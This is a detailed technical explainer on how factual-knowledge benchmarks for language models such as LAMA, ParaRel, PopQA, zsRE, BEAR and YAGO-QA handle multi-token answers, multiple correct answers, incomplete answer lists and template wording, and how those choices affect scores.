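When the answer is a single token, the tester leaves one gap and reads the masked model's ranking of its vocabulary for that gap. A three-token answer needs three gaps, so the tester must choose the number of gaps, which reveals the answer's length, and the order in which to fill them.

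Searching for an answer longer than one token requires additional settings. Beam size is the number of partial answers that the search keeps at each step. Length normalisation corrects for the lower probability of long answers, which comes from multiplying more numbers below one. The search can also use penalties for repeated words and weights for comparing candidates. Changing any of these settings could change a model's score without any change to the model, and Petroni and colleagues argue that this would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They add that producing several tokens with reliable probabilities was still an open research problem in 2019, particularly for masked models.

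The rule is also why no LAMA query has the relation in a triple as its answer. Phrases such as "was born in" take several tokens and have many equivalents.

### The vocabulary that all the models share

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens and ELMo's has about 800,000. A larger vocabulary contains more wrong answers that can outrank the right one, so the test would have been harder for ELMo. Petroni and colleagues therefore had each model rank only the tokens that all their models shared, about 21,000. This shared vocabulary is case-sensitive, and they left out the first GPT model because its vocabulary was limited and lower-case.

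Limiting answers to tokens shared by all the models lets them be tested on the same facts, but those facts then depend on which models are compared. If a later researcher adds a model that splits words differently, the shared vocabulary shrinks and more facts are dropped. Kalo and Fichtel point out that comparing models on LAMA usually requires such an intersection. Two studies can therefore both report LAMA scores but use different sets of facts.

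### Which answers remain

BERT's tokenizer first splits text at spaces and punctuation marks, then breaks up any word that is not in its vocabulary. The documentation of xmodaler, a software library that includes a copy of the tokenizer, calls these two stages punctuation splitting and wordpiece. The table shows the result for ten possible birthplaces. The first six are among BERT's answers in Petroni and colleagues' examples, so they should all be in the shared vocabulary.

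| Birthplace | Tokens in case-sensitive BERT | Possible answer in LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 1 | Yes |
| Rome | 1 | Yes |
| Naples | 1 | Yes |
| Vienna | 1 | Yes |
| London | 1 | Yes |
| Manila | 1 | Yes |
| Windhoek | At least 2 | No |
| Buenos Aires | At least 2 | No |
| New York City | At least 3 | No |
| Stratford-upon-Avon | At least 5, counting hyphens | No |

Large cities have an advantage because tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, but the rule excludes New York City and Buenos Aires while allowing Florence, which is much smaller. "Stratford" is in the vocabulary, and BERT predicts it, implausibly, as the location of the London Jazz Festival, but a fact whose recorded object is Stratford-upon-Avon is still excluded. The rule also removes facts with very good evidence, such as Morris Smith Miller's birth in New York City, which all five of Google's raters accepted.

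The three Google-RE relations that remained after the single-token rule kept very different shares of their facts. LAMA has 73% of the dates of birth that Google released (1,825 of 2,490), about 30% of the places of birth, and 25% of the places of death (765 of 3,042). Part of the loss has other causes, since Google's release included some triples that the raters had rejected. But these differences are what one would expect if a year usually fits in one token and a place name often does not.

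The SQuAD part of LAMA has just 305 questions. Each had to have a one-token answer and make sense without the passage it came from. For a fair comparison with language models, Petroni and colleagues also limited DrQA, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia, to one-token answers. DrQA got 37.5% right, against 17.4% for the larger version of BERT.

Other tokenizers would remove different facts. Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 United Nations member countries and found that the case-sensitive version of BERT splits 32% of them and the version that ignores capitals 27%. RoBERTa, a later masked model from Facebook, splits 88%. They also counted how many of LAMA's existing facts a tester would have to discard for RoBERTa and for its multilingual relative, XLM-RoBERTa:

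| Relation | Facts lost with XLM-RoBERTa | Facts lost with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 74% | 80% |
| Capital | 46% | 90% |
| Capital of | 32% | 82% |
| Official language | 31% | 45% |
| Instrument | 59% | 100% |
| Instance of | 29% | 67% |
| Average for LAMA | 32% | 63% |

Antarctica is the answer to 72% of LAMA's continent questions, so if a tokenizer splits that name into several tokens, the single-token requirement excludes most of that relation's questions.

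The RoBERTa column may overstate how many facts the single-token requirement removes. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps many common words whole only when a space precedes them. The column shows every instrument lost, presumably including the piano and the guitar, which suggests that the answers were tokenized without the space. In an ordinary sentence the answer follows a space, so fewer facts would be lost.

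### Longer answers in CounterFact, zsRE and PopQA

CounterFact takes its objects from ParaRel, which draws on the same facts as LAMA, so many of them are probably single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. The examples that Meng and colleagues print are consistent with this, since Microsoft, Scotland, Frankfurt and medicine are all single words. CounterFact also has fewer different objects per relation, about 60 compared with about 150 in LAMA.

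However, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 and GPT-J, which don't use BERT's vocabulary. GPT-2 splits text much as RoBERTa does, but the share of CounterFact objects that take several tokens is probably much lower than the 63% in the table, because CounterFact's prompts stop just before the object, so the object has a space in front of it.

For the objects that do split, the tester needs a rule. An edit succeeds in CounterFact if the model finds the new object more probable than the old one, and there are at least three ways to work out the probability of an object with several tokens:

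- Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens puts longer names at a disadvantage.
- Averaging them can favour longer names, because the last pieces of a word are often easy to guess from the first.
- Using only the first token cannot separate New York from New Delhi.

The same difficulty affects causal tracing, the method that Meng and colleagues used to find which parts of a model are involved in recalling a fact. They had GPT-2 XL continue prompts made from CounterFact and kept cases in which it generated the correct object before any other capitalised word. They then cut the text just before the object and sampled 1,000 of these prompts. This selection works for objects of any length, but they report the probability of "the correct object token", which averaged 27.0% normally and 8.5% after they disturbed the model's representation of the subject. When an object has several tokens, that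 probability describes only one of them, most likely the first, so a high probability for "New" would not necessarily mean that the model had recalled "New York".

The original zsRE needed no limit on answer length because its reading program marked words in the sentence it was given, and Levy and colleagues compared those words with the recorded answer. In the editing version, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes the model's top choice. PopQA lets a model write freely and accepts a response that contains a recorded answer, so a longer answer such as "New York City" is no harder to score than "Florence".

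### The same relations with long answers restored

Veseli and colleagues dropped the single-token rule but kept LAMA's 41 relations. They wanted to use a model to fill gaps in Wikidata, where nobody knows in advance whether a missing answer is one token long. For their dataset, WD-Known, they sampled up to 100,000 subjects per relation and recorded every valid object for each subject.

About 1.9 million of the nearly 4 million triples, or 47%, have an object that BERT splits into more than one token. BERT could answer with only one token, so it was bound to get these wrong. The average relation has around 17,300 different objects, more than a hundred times as many as in LAMA.

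The results below show the share of facts that BERT could answer before its precision fell below 90%:

| Relation | LAMA | WD-Known |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68% | 61% |
| Official language | 37% | 25% |
| Languages spoken | 33% | 26% |
| Manufacturer | 86% | 3% |
| Capital of | 81% | 0.6% |
| Developer | 64% | 4% |
| Headquarters | 52% | 4% |
| Place of birth | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 41 relations | 16% | 3% |

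Scores on the three language relations fell fairly little, and they account for most of the remaining average. Language names are few and mostly single words. The score for place of birth hardly changed because BERT's score was already close to zero.

The drop can't be attributed to long answers alone. WD-Known's subjects are a random sample of Wikidata, including many without a Wikipedia article, whereas LAMA's subjects all have one. The measure also magnifies the effect of questions that BERT cannot answer. If BERT gives confident wrong answers to some of these, its precision falls below 90% early, and correct answers given with less confidence no longer count. Scoring BERT only on the one-token facts in WD-Known would show how much of the drop comes from the choice of subjects.

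A second experiment gives more direct evidence about vocabulary. Veseli and colleagues trained BERT further on 80% of the facts for each of eight relations and tested it on the rest. This raised the average from 12% to 24%. When they also added up to 2,000 objects per relation to the vocabulary as new tokens, the average reached 29%.

The extra tokens mattered most for companies. Further training alone reduced the manufacturer score from 3% to zero, because the model answered "Xiao" for Xiaomi and "Len" for Lenovo. With the new tokens, the score rose to 15%. When it gave partial names like these, the model had apparently identified the right company but had no single token for its full name, so LAMA's scoring would have counted the fact as missing from the model.

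Even with new tokens, the score stayed at zero for the headquarters relation, where the model had answered "Wind" for Windhoek. Further training also teaches a model which answers are common for a relation, so the 29% does not measure what BERT knew beforehand.

### Comparing whole sentences in BEAR

Wiland and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the model a list of candidate answers. For each fact in BEAR, a program puts every candidate into the template and calculates the probability the model assigns to each complete sentence. The model gets the fact right if it ranks the true sentence first.

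In the paper's example, the template is "The capital of [X] is [Y]" and the subject is Uganda. The sentence with Kampala scores −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8. These scores are logarithms of probabilities, so the one closest to zero belongs to the most probable sentence. Because the program scores complete sentences, it can compare names of different lengths without searching for an answer or deciding how many blanks to leave.

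For a causal model, the score of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

A masked model doesn't give a probability for a whole sentence, so BEAR uses a pseudo-log-likelihood instead. BEAR hides each token in turn, takes the model's probability for that token given the others, and adds up the logarithms. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and any of these is easy to guess when the other two are visible. So when BEAR hides one piece of a word, it also hides the later pieces.

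Adding the token scores works better than averaging them. The last token of "souvenir" is almost certain given the first two, so averaging makes the word look more probable than it should. Wiland and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they scored only the answer's tokens instead of the whole sentence.

To keep its lists of candidate answers fair, BEAR filtered facts as well as relations. It removed entities without an English label and subjects whose names give away the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about its manufacturer. Its researchers used GPT-4 to flag answers of the wrong kind, such as a job title where a relation normally has a named person, and decided each case themselves. They also made every answer within a relation occur equally often. The full version has 40,916 facts and 78 relations.

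Scoring whole sentences takes a lot of computation. With 25 candidates and ten-token sentences, a masked model has to run about 250 times for each fact, compared with once in LAMA. The benchmark therefore has a smaller version for normal use, with 7,731 facts and 60 relations. In 46 of these relations, several subjects share each answer, and there are at most 25 candidates (about 23 on average). The other 14 are one-to-one relations with up to 60 candidates. Random guessing would score 4.7% overall.

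Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Type | Parameters | BEAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Causal | 13 billion | 66.9% |
| Mistral | Causal | 7 billion | 65.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Causal | 1.6 billion | 26.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 355 million | 21.5% |
| BERT-large | Masked | 335 million | 19.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | Causal | 355 million | 19.0% |
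| BERT-base | Masked | 109 million | 18.4% |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 137 million | 13.5% |

Models of different types now have scores on the same facts without needing a common vocabulary. At similar sizes, the masked models did slightly better.

The BEAR paper compares its facts with LAMA's by taking the relations that the two datasets share and scoring models on both with the same templates and the whole-sentence method. The models did worse on BEAR's facts, and the gaps between models were smaller. Because the scoring was the same, the difference comes from the facts. The paper attributes it to BEAR's even spread of answers and its lack of names that give away the answer, and suggests that models trained on Wikipedia, such as BERT, had an advantage on LAMA. The comparison does not show that long answers are harder than short ones.

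BEAR also sets a different task, in which the model ranks sentences containing candidate answers. A model that would never produce "Thimphu" unprompted may still rank the sentence that contains it above 24 alternatives.

### BEAR in 2026

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, used BEAR to test 21 causal and 8 masked models, including some much newer than those in the original study. The models' scores still varied widely. BERT-large scored 19.3%, ModernBERT-large, a newer masked model, scored 22.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 62.2%. None scored above 62.4%, and all were fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

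They mainly asked whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, a property called calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a set of answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. To measure this, they converted the sentence scores for each fact into probabilities that add up to one. Most of the models were overconfident, and the masked models were worse calibrated than causal models with similar accuracy.

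BERT-base and GPT-2 medium both got about 18% of the facts right. The researchers took the gap between a model's first and second choices as its confidence, and rated these estimates with the Brier score, where lower is better. GPT-2 medium scored 0.179, while BERT-base scored 0.276, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always claiming to be 50% sure. Kissling and colleagues believe the main reason for the difference is that a pseudo-log-likelihood is not a true probability for a sentence. If so, BEAR's accuracy figures can be compared across the two types of model, but its confidence figures are less comparable.

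They also tested four ways of combining token scores. Summing them over the whole sentence again gave the best overall result. Averaging them gave better calibration but considerably lower accuracy.

The score depends heavily on the number of candidates. GPT-2 large got 49% of the one-to-one facts right when Kissling and colleagues gave it five options, while Wiland and colleagues had reported 20% with the full set of up to 60. Calibration also depends on the number of options, though for masked models and larger causal ones it stopped improving after 15 to 20. Most of BEAR's relations have more options than that. Kissling and colleagues give an average of 6.5 options for relations in which subjects share answers, but this seems to be a mistake, since 6.5 is the average number of facts per answer in the original description.

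## Deciding how many correct answers a question may have

Several later papers describe LAMA as a test of facts with a single right answer. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) states that LAMA assumes one object per relation. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) includes LAMA among evaluations limited to questions with one valid answer. A related belief is that factual probes mostly used one-to-one relations.

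Only two of the 41 relations in the T-REx part of LAMA are one-to-one. Another 16, which account for 38% of the facts, are many-to-many.

Later benchmark builders preferred one correct object per subject but let many subjects share an object. ParaRel treats 31 of its 38 relations this way, and the smaller version of BEAR has no many-to-many relations. Having one correct object per subject avoids the need for a rule about a subject's other true objects.

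### LAMA's results by cardinality

Petroni and colleagues compared the language models with a frequency baseline. For each relation, the baseline ranks objects by how often they occur among the test answers, so the most common one always comes first. For continents, where 72% of the answers are Antarctica, it would score 72%. Because the baseline uses the test answers, its score is the highest a model could get by giving the same answer to every question about a relation.

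| Cardinality | Relations | Facts | Frequency baseline (P@1) | BERT-large (P@1) | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.78% | 74.5% | 72.72 |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.85% | 34.2% | 10.35 |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 21.95% | 24.3% | 2.35 |
| All | 41 | 34,039 | 22.03% | 32.3% | 10.27 |

One of the two one-to-one relations is *capital of*. The other is almost certainly its reverse, *capital*, because no other relation on the list of 41 matches subjects and objects so exclusively. If so, the 74.5% measures how well BERT answers questions about capitals, asked in both directions, and is weak evidence about one-to-one relations in general.

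The two one-to-one relations also account for about a third of BERT's lead over the baseline. Summed over all 41 relations, the lead is about 421 points, and 145 of those come from these two.

On many-to-many relations, BERT-large barely beat the baseline, so its score alone gives little reason to think it was doing more than naming common objects. It may still have known more than 2% of the facts, because the questions it answered correctly may not be the ones the baseline got right. The four non-BERT models did worse than the baseline on both many-to-one and many-to-many relations.

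The relation extraction program shows the opposite pattern. With its artificial aid, it scored 36.7% on many-to-many relations, well above BERT-large, but only 10.0% on one-to-one relations. Poor matching may explain the low one-to-one score, since the T-REx aligner AllEnt was right only 40% of the time on capitals.

BERT may score low on many-to-many relations because the prompts are ambiguous. *How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) gives the example of the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer, who played for both Bayern Munich and Germany. If the prompt begins with "Ronaldo plays for Portugal", the reader can tell that the answer should be a national team.

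They tested this on LAMA by putting ten completed examples with similar subjects before each prompt. BERT-large's score on many-to-many relations rose from 24.8% in their own run to 37.2%. Its score on many-to-one relations rose slightly more, from 34.2% to 47.9%, so the examples must also help with something other than having several true objects. On one-to-one relations, where the prompt was already clear, the score fell from 74.5% to 68.7%.

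Some of the improvement may also come from the model copying answers from the examples. The score for continents rose by 55.8 points with five examples, and Antarctica is so common among the answers that five examples will nearly always include it.

### Four rules applied to one person

LAMA, ParaRel, PopQA and zsRE all include the occupation relation, so one person can illustrate all four rules. Levy and colleagues use a sentence that describes Steve Jobs as a businessman, inventor and industrial designer. Suppose Wikidata lists exactly these three occupations for him, and a model asked for his occupation ranks "businessman" first, "engineer" second and "inventor" third.

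**LAMA** treats each triple as a separate question. It excludes "industrial designer" because the phrase is more than one token, which leaves two questions with identical wording. Before ranking the answers to each question, the tester removes the other recorded objects from the candidates, a rule that Petroni and colleagues took from earlier research on completing databases. The model gets "businessman" right. For "inventor", the tester removes "businessman", but the model still ranks "engineer" higher, so it scores one out of two.

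The removal lets a model get all of a subject's objects right under P@1, rather than at most one, but only if it ranks every recorded object above every other word. A model whose first answer is always true can therefore still fail most questions about a subject with many objects, which may partly explain the low many-to-many scores.

In ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues measure consistency only for relations that they expect to have one answer per subject. They exclude shared borders, for example, because a model can name a different neighbour each time and still be right. For the seven many-to-many relations, they measure only whether the model returns its answers in the same order.

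Elazar and colleagues count profession among ParaRel's single-answer relations. If a model calls Steve Jobs a businessman when the question is worded one way and an inventor when it is worded another, ParaRel counts the answers as inconsistent, even though both are correct. ParaRel has 31 single-answer relations, while LAMA had only 25, including two one-to-one relations, so Elazar and colleagues must have reclassified at least six.

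**PopQA** counts a response as correct if it contains any object that Wikidata records for the subject and relation, according to *When Not to Trust Language Models*. For Jobs's occupation, "inventor", "businessman" and "He was an engineer and businessman" are all correct. This is the most generous of the four rules, and it gives the same score to a model that knows one of his occupations and a model that knows all three.

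In **zsRE**, the answer set contains the answers that appear in one sentence. All three of Jobs's occupations count because the sentence mentions them all; if it had mentioned only "inventor", that would have been the only correct answer. Fewer than 5% of the examples have more than one answer, and Levy and colleagues' system always returns a single stretch of text. This may cover two answers, such as "United States and Canada", so the scoring ignores the word "and".

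A zsRE question can also have no correct answer. Levy and colleagues made more than two million such examples by pairing a question with a sentence that doesn't answer it. In one, the question is whom John McCain married, and the sentence is about his choice of Sarah Palin as running mate. The system should reply that the sentence has no answer. In a sample of 40 of these examples, 14 contained a plausible wrong answer like Palin. The system gave a wrong answer to two of those 14 and to one of the other 26.

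Accepting only the answers found in one sentence makes sense for a reading test. An editing test leaves that sentence out, so nothing in the prompt limits the answer to the occupations the sentence mentioned.

### Incomplete lists of answers

All four rules depend on the recorded objects being complete. LAMA includes the prompt "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", with Uganda as the object being tested. BERT-large ranked India first and Uganda second. Because Kenya does have diplomatic relations with India, the tester should remove India from the ranking and count Uganda as correct.

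That happens only if the data include the triple for Kenya and India. The triple could easily be missing, because LAMA includes only matched triples, and at most 1,000 per relation. Petroni and colleagues write that they removed the valid objects found in "the training data", but they don't explain which data they mean or whether the rankings they print come from before or after the removal.

Removing other correct answers from the ranking doesn't put the expected answer first if a false answer also ranks above it. For "Sodium sulfide consists of ___", BERT-large ranked water first, sulfur second and sodium third. Sulfur is correct, but removing it still leaves water above sodium.

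Some ParaRel relations that are supposed to have a single answer have several. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, searched its data for subjects that appear more than once under the same relation. For *official language*, they found 280 such entries out of 900 and removed the whole relation. For other relations, they removed only the repeated entries. One pair of entries listed Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, a planned games console. Even the *capital* relation had 14 repeated entries out of 471.

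A few repeats were exact copies caused by shared names. "Audi R8" appears twice with Audi as its maker because Wikidata has one item for the racing car and another for the road car. The cleaning reduced ParaRel's single-answer data from 23,097 entries to 21,830. (The data also contain *part of*, so that was not one of the three relations that Elazar and colleagues dropped from LAMA's list.)

A search like this finds a second answer only if the data include it. Each of the 821 profession entries names a different person, although some of these people surely had more than one profession. Hagström and colleagues mention that someone could be both a diplomat and a politician. If the data record only "politician", a model that answers "diplomat" is marked wrong on accuracy, and a model that answers "diplomat" once and "politician" once is marked inconsistent.

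PopQA reduces the problem by accepting every answer Wikidata records, but it still marks a true occupation wrong if no editor has added it. Its matching rule can also accept wrong answers. Read literally, the rule counts "Nigeria" as correct when the recorded country is Niger, because the longer word contains the accepted answer. It would also accept "either Spain or France" for a town in Spain.

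### True answers in different words

Even with a complete list of correct answers, a tester has to recognise a true answer when the model words it differently. In ParaRel, a model can give either Glasgow or Scotland as someone's birthplace, and both may be true. But the consistency measure requires the same answer each time, so a model that alternates between the two scores lower.

Hagström and colleagues found overlapping options like these in 12 of the 30 relations they kept. For religion, the options include "Christian", "Christianity" and "Catholicism". BERT-large gave matching answers for 51% of prompt pairs in the 12 relations with overlap and 67% in the other 18. For the largest LLaMA model, which had 65 billion parameters, the figures were 67% and 74%. The two groups contain different relations, so the gap may have other causes. The larger version of Atlas, a model that searches Wikipedia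 before answering, showed almost no gap.

On zsRE, differences in wording explained more of the apparent mistakes than missing Wikidata entries did. Of the 50 errors that Levy and colleagues examined, 42% were answers that received no credit because they had the wrong boundaries, such as "8 February 1985" where the record had only "1985". Levy and colleagues attributed only 18% of the errors to the system alone.

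PopQA would accept the longer date because it contains the shorter one. But it can reject a model's answer that is shorter than the recorded one. "New York" does not contain "New York City", so PopQA would reject it unless the accepted answers also included "New York".

### YAGO-QA and retrieval-constrained decoding

El Hamdani and colleagues tried to measure how much knowledge this kind of scoring misses. They wanted cleaner facts than Wikidata's, which included "independent politician" as a political party, for example. So they used YAGO, a database built from Wikidata that enforces rules about the kinds and number of subjects and objects a relation can have. Those rules remove about 28% of Wikidata's triples.

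Their dataset, YAGO-QA, covers 50 relations, including spouse, author and head of government. They chose them as follows:

- They kept only facts about entities with a Wikipedia page, to make it more likely that the models had encountered them in training.
- They left out dates, postal codes and similar values, which ordinary exact matching can handle.
- They required at least 200 subjects per relation and sampled up to 400, with all the objects recorded for each one.
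- They checked that each fact was also in Wikidata, in case YAGO was out of date.

The result is 19,137 questions with an average of two answers each. About a third of the questions have more than one answer, so El Hamdani and colleagues give credit for partly correct lists. In one example, the question is which teams Lionel Messi has played for, and the recorded answers are Argentina, Barcelona, Paris Saint-Germain and Inter Miami. If a model names the three clubs and Spain, its precision is 75% because three of its four answers are correct, and its recall is 75% because it found three of the four recorded answers. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is also 75%.

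To deal with differences in wording, they restrict what the model can write. This is retrieval-constrained decoding:

1. A program collects every object that YAGO records for the relation, such as all the teams that any player has belonged to.
2. It gives each object one standard name, taken from the title of its Wikipedia page.
3. It arranges the names in a tree, in which names that start with the same tokens share a branch.
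4. The model answers the question, but at each step it can choose only a token that continues one of the names.
5. After completing a name, it can either stop or add a separator and start another.

The program doesn't change the model's parameters or give it information about which objects belong to which subject. El Hamdani and colleagues compared this method with ordinary decoding, in which the model can generate any text. They also tested an intermediate version, in which the model could generate any of 3.6 million names, not only those that fit the relation.

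| What the model could write | Llama-3.1-8B (F1) | Llama-3.1-70B (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 20.8% | 32.3% |
| Any of 3.6 million standard names | 29.1% | 35.8% |
| Only names recorded as objects of the relation | 33.0% | 46.0% |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary evaluation substantially underestimates what models know. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference is 13.7 points, but only 3.5 of those come from making it use standard names. The other 10.2 come from limiting its answers to objects of the right relation, which also rules out many wrong answers and so makes the questions easier. For the smaller model, standard names account for 8.3 of the 12.2 points.

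Their printed examples are similarly mixed. The unrestricted model answered in a full sentence that the Washington Square Arch was made of marble, which differs in wording and precision from the recorded answer, "Tuckahoe marble". But when asked for the language of an Indian television series, the model answered Punjabi when unrestricted and Hindi, the recorded answer, when restricted. Exact-match scoring didn't hide a correct answer in that case, because Punjabi and Hindi are different languages.

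The estimate also depends on how strictly the testers scored the unrestricted answers. They required an exact match. The gap would probably be smaller under PopQA's rule, which also counts a correct name inside a longer response.

The same experiment on KAMEL's questions suggests that strict scoring can also conceal differences between models. Both Llama models scored 8.7% with ordinary decoding, but with retrieval-constrained decoding the smaller one scored 17.6% and the larger one 32.0%. One of the larger model's biggest gains was on singers' voice types, where its score rose from zero to 45.3%. But there are only a few voice types, so a list of the permitted answers makes guessing much easier.

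### Asking for the whole list

The LM-KBC challenges (short for language models and knowledge base construction) test relations with several objects more directly, by giving a system a subject and a relation and asking for every object. There may be none, one or hundreds. New Zealand has no land borders, so the correct list of its neighbours is empty, while the entry for the Nobel Prize in Physics has 229 recipients. The challenges ran from 2022 to 2025, and the AKBC Shared Task 2026 continues them.

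The 2026 task has six relations and 475 test questions. Systems can't look anything up or train the model further, and they can use at most 32 billion parameters. The organisers supply alternative names for each object, so a true answer in different words is more likely to count. They accept a number if it is within 5% of the recorded value.

Bui and colleagues entered REAP, a system that gives a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model different instructions for each relation. For borders, the model goes through the east, west, south and north of the country in turn. For awards, it goes through the recipients period by period. For places of death and stock exchange listings, it first checks whether there should be an answer, because the person may still be alive or the company may be private.

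REAP's overall F1 score was 0.62, compared with 0.30 for the organisers' baseline, which used a smaller model. The results varied widely:

| Relation | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Countries that share a land border | 0.95 |
| Area | 0.77 |
| Stock exchange where a company trades | 0.73 |
| City of death | 0.53 |
| Winners of an award | 0.37 |
| Capacity of a venue | 0.23 |

These figures come from the makers themselves, one of whom, Nguyen, is also an author of the paper that describes the task. The award score is based on only ten questions, so a different selection could easily change it.

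Bui and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested the rest on a separate set of questions. Without the step that allows an empty answer, the overall score fell from 0.65 to 0.57, as the model invented places of death and stock exchange listings. Without any step-by-step reasoning, the overall score fell to 0.43, and the score for borders fell from 0.98 to 0.27. The facts stored in the model were the same each time, so a low score on a many-to-many relation can reflect how the tester asked for the list as well as what the model knows.

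A benchmark that allows empty answers can still penalize a model for gaps in the records. For city of death, the correct response is an empty list both when the person is alive and when the city is unknown. A model that names the right city is therefore marked wrong if the person's place of death is missing from the data.

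## Writing a template or question for each relation

Writing a separate question for every fact is expensive. Levy and colleagues mention an earlier dataset, Simple QA, with roughly 100,000 questions written this way. For zsRE, they instead paid people to write questions for whole relations and got more than 30 million examples for about $1,250. A shared template also makes the facts within a relation easier to compare, because the wording is the same for every subject.

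Each relation needs a sentence that makes sense with all of its subjects and has the recorded object as its answer. Such a sentence is easy to write for place of birth but much harder for Wikidata's "applies to jurisdiction" relation, because its subjects include parliaments and national flags. A benchmark builder who can't find a suitable sentence has to drop the relation, drop the facts that don't fit, or accept a sentence that reads badly for some subjects.

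### Writing and testing zsRE's questions

Levy and colleagues measured how many relations they lost at this step. They started with the 178 relations that had at least 100 examples each, which together covered 99.77% of their data. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and proceeded as follows:

1. A worker saw four sentences about different subjects, with an x in place of each subject's name and a line under each answer.
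2. The worker wrote three different questions about x. The underlined words had to be the right answer to each question in all four sentences.
3. Three workers did this for each of three sets of sentences. The whole exercise ran twice, once with the relation's name on display and once without it. This could produce 54 questions per relation, of which about 40 were distinct on average.
4. In a second round, workers received each question with a real name in it and a new sentence. They answered from the sentence or marked the question as unanswerable.
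5. Levy and colleagues kept a question if the workers' answers matched the recorded ones in at least six cases out of ten and overlapped with them well enough on average.

Because the subject was hidden, workers had to infer the relation from the sentences. For *country*, one set of sentences described a wine region of France, the capital of Mexico, a territory of the United States and a mountain range that crosses the United States and Canada. "In which country is x?" gives the underlined answer every time, but "Where is x?" could also be answered with "North America", which the sentence about Mexico's capital mentions.

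The overlap test used F1, calculated on the words of each answer. If the record has "businessman" and a worker marks "American businessman", half of the worker's words are right and none is missing, which gives an F1 of 0.67. To pass, a question needed an average F1 of at least 0.75. Workers often included an extra word with the right answer, so Levy and colleagues set a fairly low threshold for exact matches and added this second test.

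After the checks, 1,192 questions remained for 120 relations, or about ten per relation. The other 58 relations, almost a third of the 178, had no questions left. If the average of 40 distinct questions per relation held for all 178, about one question in six passed.

A relation could fail this test even if it can be put into a question. Levy and colleagues blame noisy distant supervision and "little annotator quality control" for the 58 failures. If only half of the sentences matched to a relation actually state the fact, even a perfect question would get about five right answers out of ten and fail. Careless workers would have the same effect. Some of the 58 relations may have been too broad or obscure for a single question, but Levy and colleagues do not say how many. The test favours relations that Wikipedia states plainly in one sentence.

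The number of questions per relation also mattered. When Levy and colleagues trained their reading program on one question per relation, it scored an F1 of 75.8% on new subjects, compared with 89.4% when they trained it on several. With several questions in training, an unfamiliar wording lowered its F1 by only about 3.5 points. The program reads the answer in a sentence, so these results are weak evidence of how wording affects recall from memory.

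### Handwritten templates in LAMA, ParaRel and PopQA

For the Wikidata part of LAMA, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation themselves and describe no separate check of the wording. For the common-sense facts from ConceptNet, they instead took an existing sentence that contained the subject and object and hid the object. For the SQuAD part, they rewrote each question by hand, turning "Who developed the theory of relativity?" into "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". Both methods avoid forcing different facts into the same template, but the first needs a suitable sentence for every fact and the second needs manual work.

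A template's wording can allow or favor answers other than the recorded one. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", the recorded answer is the Philippines, and BERT-large's first four choices were Manila, Philippines, February and December. The months fit grammatically because "created in" can introduce either a place or a date. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first and "dog", the recorded answer, third. The template for citizenship is "[X] is ___ citizen". Its recorded answers are countries, so the expected completion for an Italian would be "Italy", although "Italian" is the word that fits the sentence.

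Elazar and colleagues needed several wordings of each relation for ParaRel, and they built the set in four steps:

1. They started from LAMA's template for each relation.
2. They added paraphrases from a collection called LPAQA, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, had generated automatically. Many of these were not true paraphrases, so they kept only the correct ones.
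3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained a subject and object from T-REx, using a search engine that can look for grammatical structures, and extracted further templates by hand.
4. They wrote more paraphrases themselves.

Two more experts then corrected the templates and discarded any they could not agree on. The final set has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation and an average of 8.63. In a sample of 100 template pairs, the most common change was a synonym, which occurred in 41 pairs, such as "[X] died in [Y]" and "[X] expired at [Y]".

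To check the quality of the paraphrases, Elazar and colleagues asked graduate students in natural language processing whether 156 pairs of sentences were paraphrases, with 61 unrelated pairs mixed in as controls. The students agreed with the researchers on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. These figures are probably somewhat high, because each pair had only one judge and the researchers asked students to judge a pair again whenever they disagreed with the original label, so that they could correct slips.

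PopQA has 16 handwritten questions, one for each relation. A question can specify the kind of answer required, as "In what city was [subj] born?" does, which avoids the problem with "created in". *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports trying various templates and finding the results "fairly robust". One reason may be that the prompts for most of the models included 15 solved examples before each question, which would have shown what sort of answer to give. The GPT-3 models got no examples, to save money. Robust results also don't guarantee stable answers, since a model could score 25% with each of two templates but get largely different facts right.

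### Templates that fit only some subjects

ParaRel's templates for *genre* suit only music, so Elazar and colleagues removed answers from other fields. This makes the prompts read more naturally but narrows the relation.

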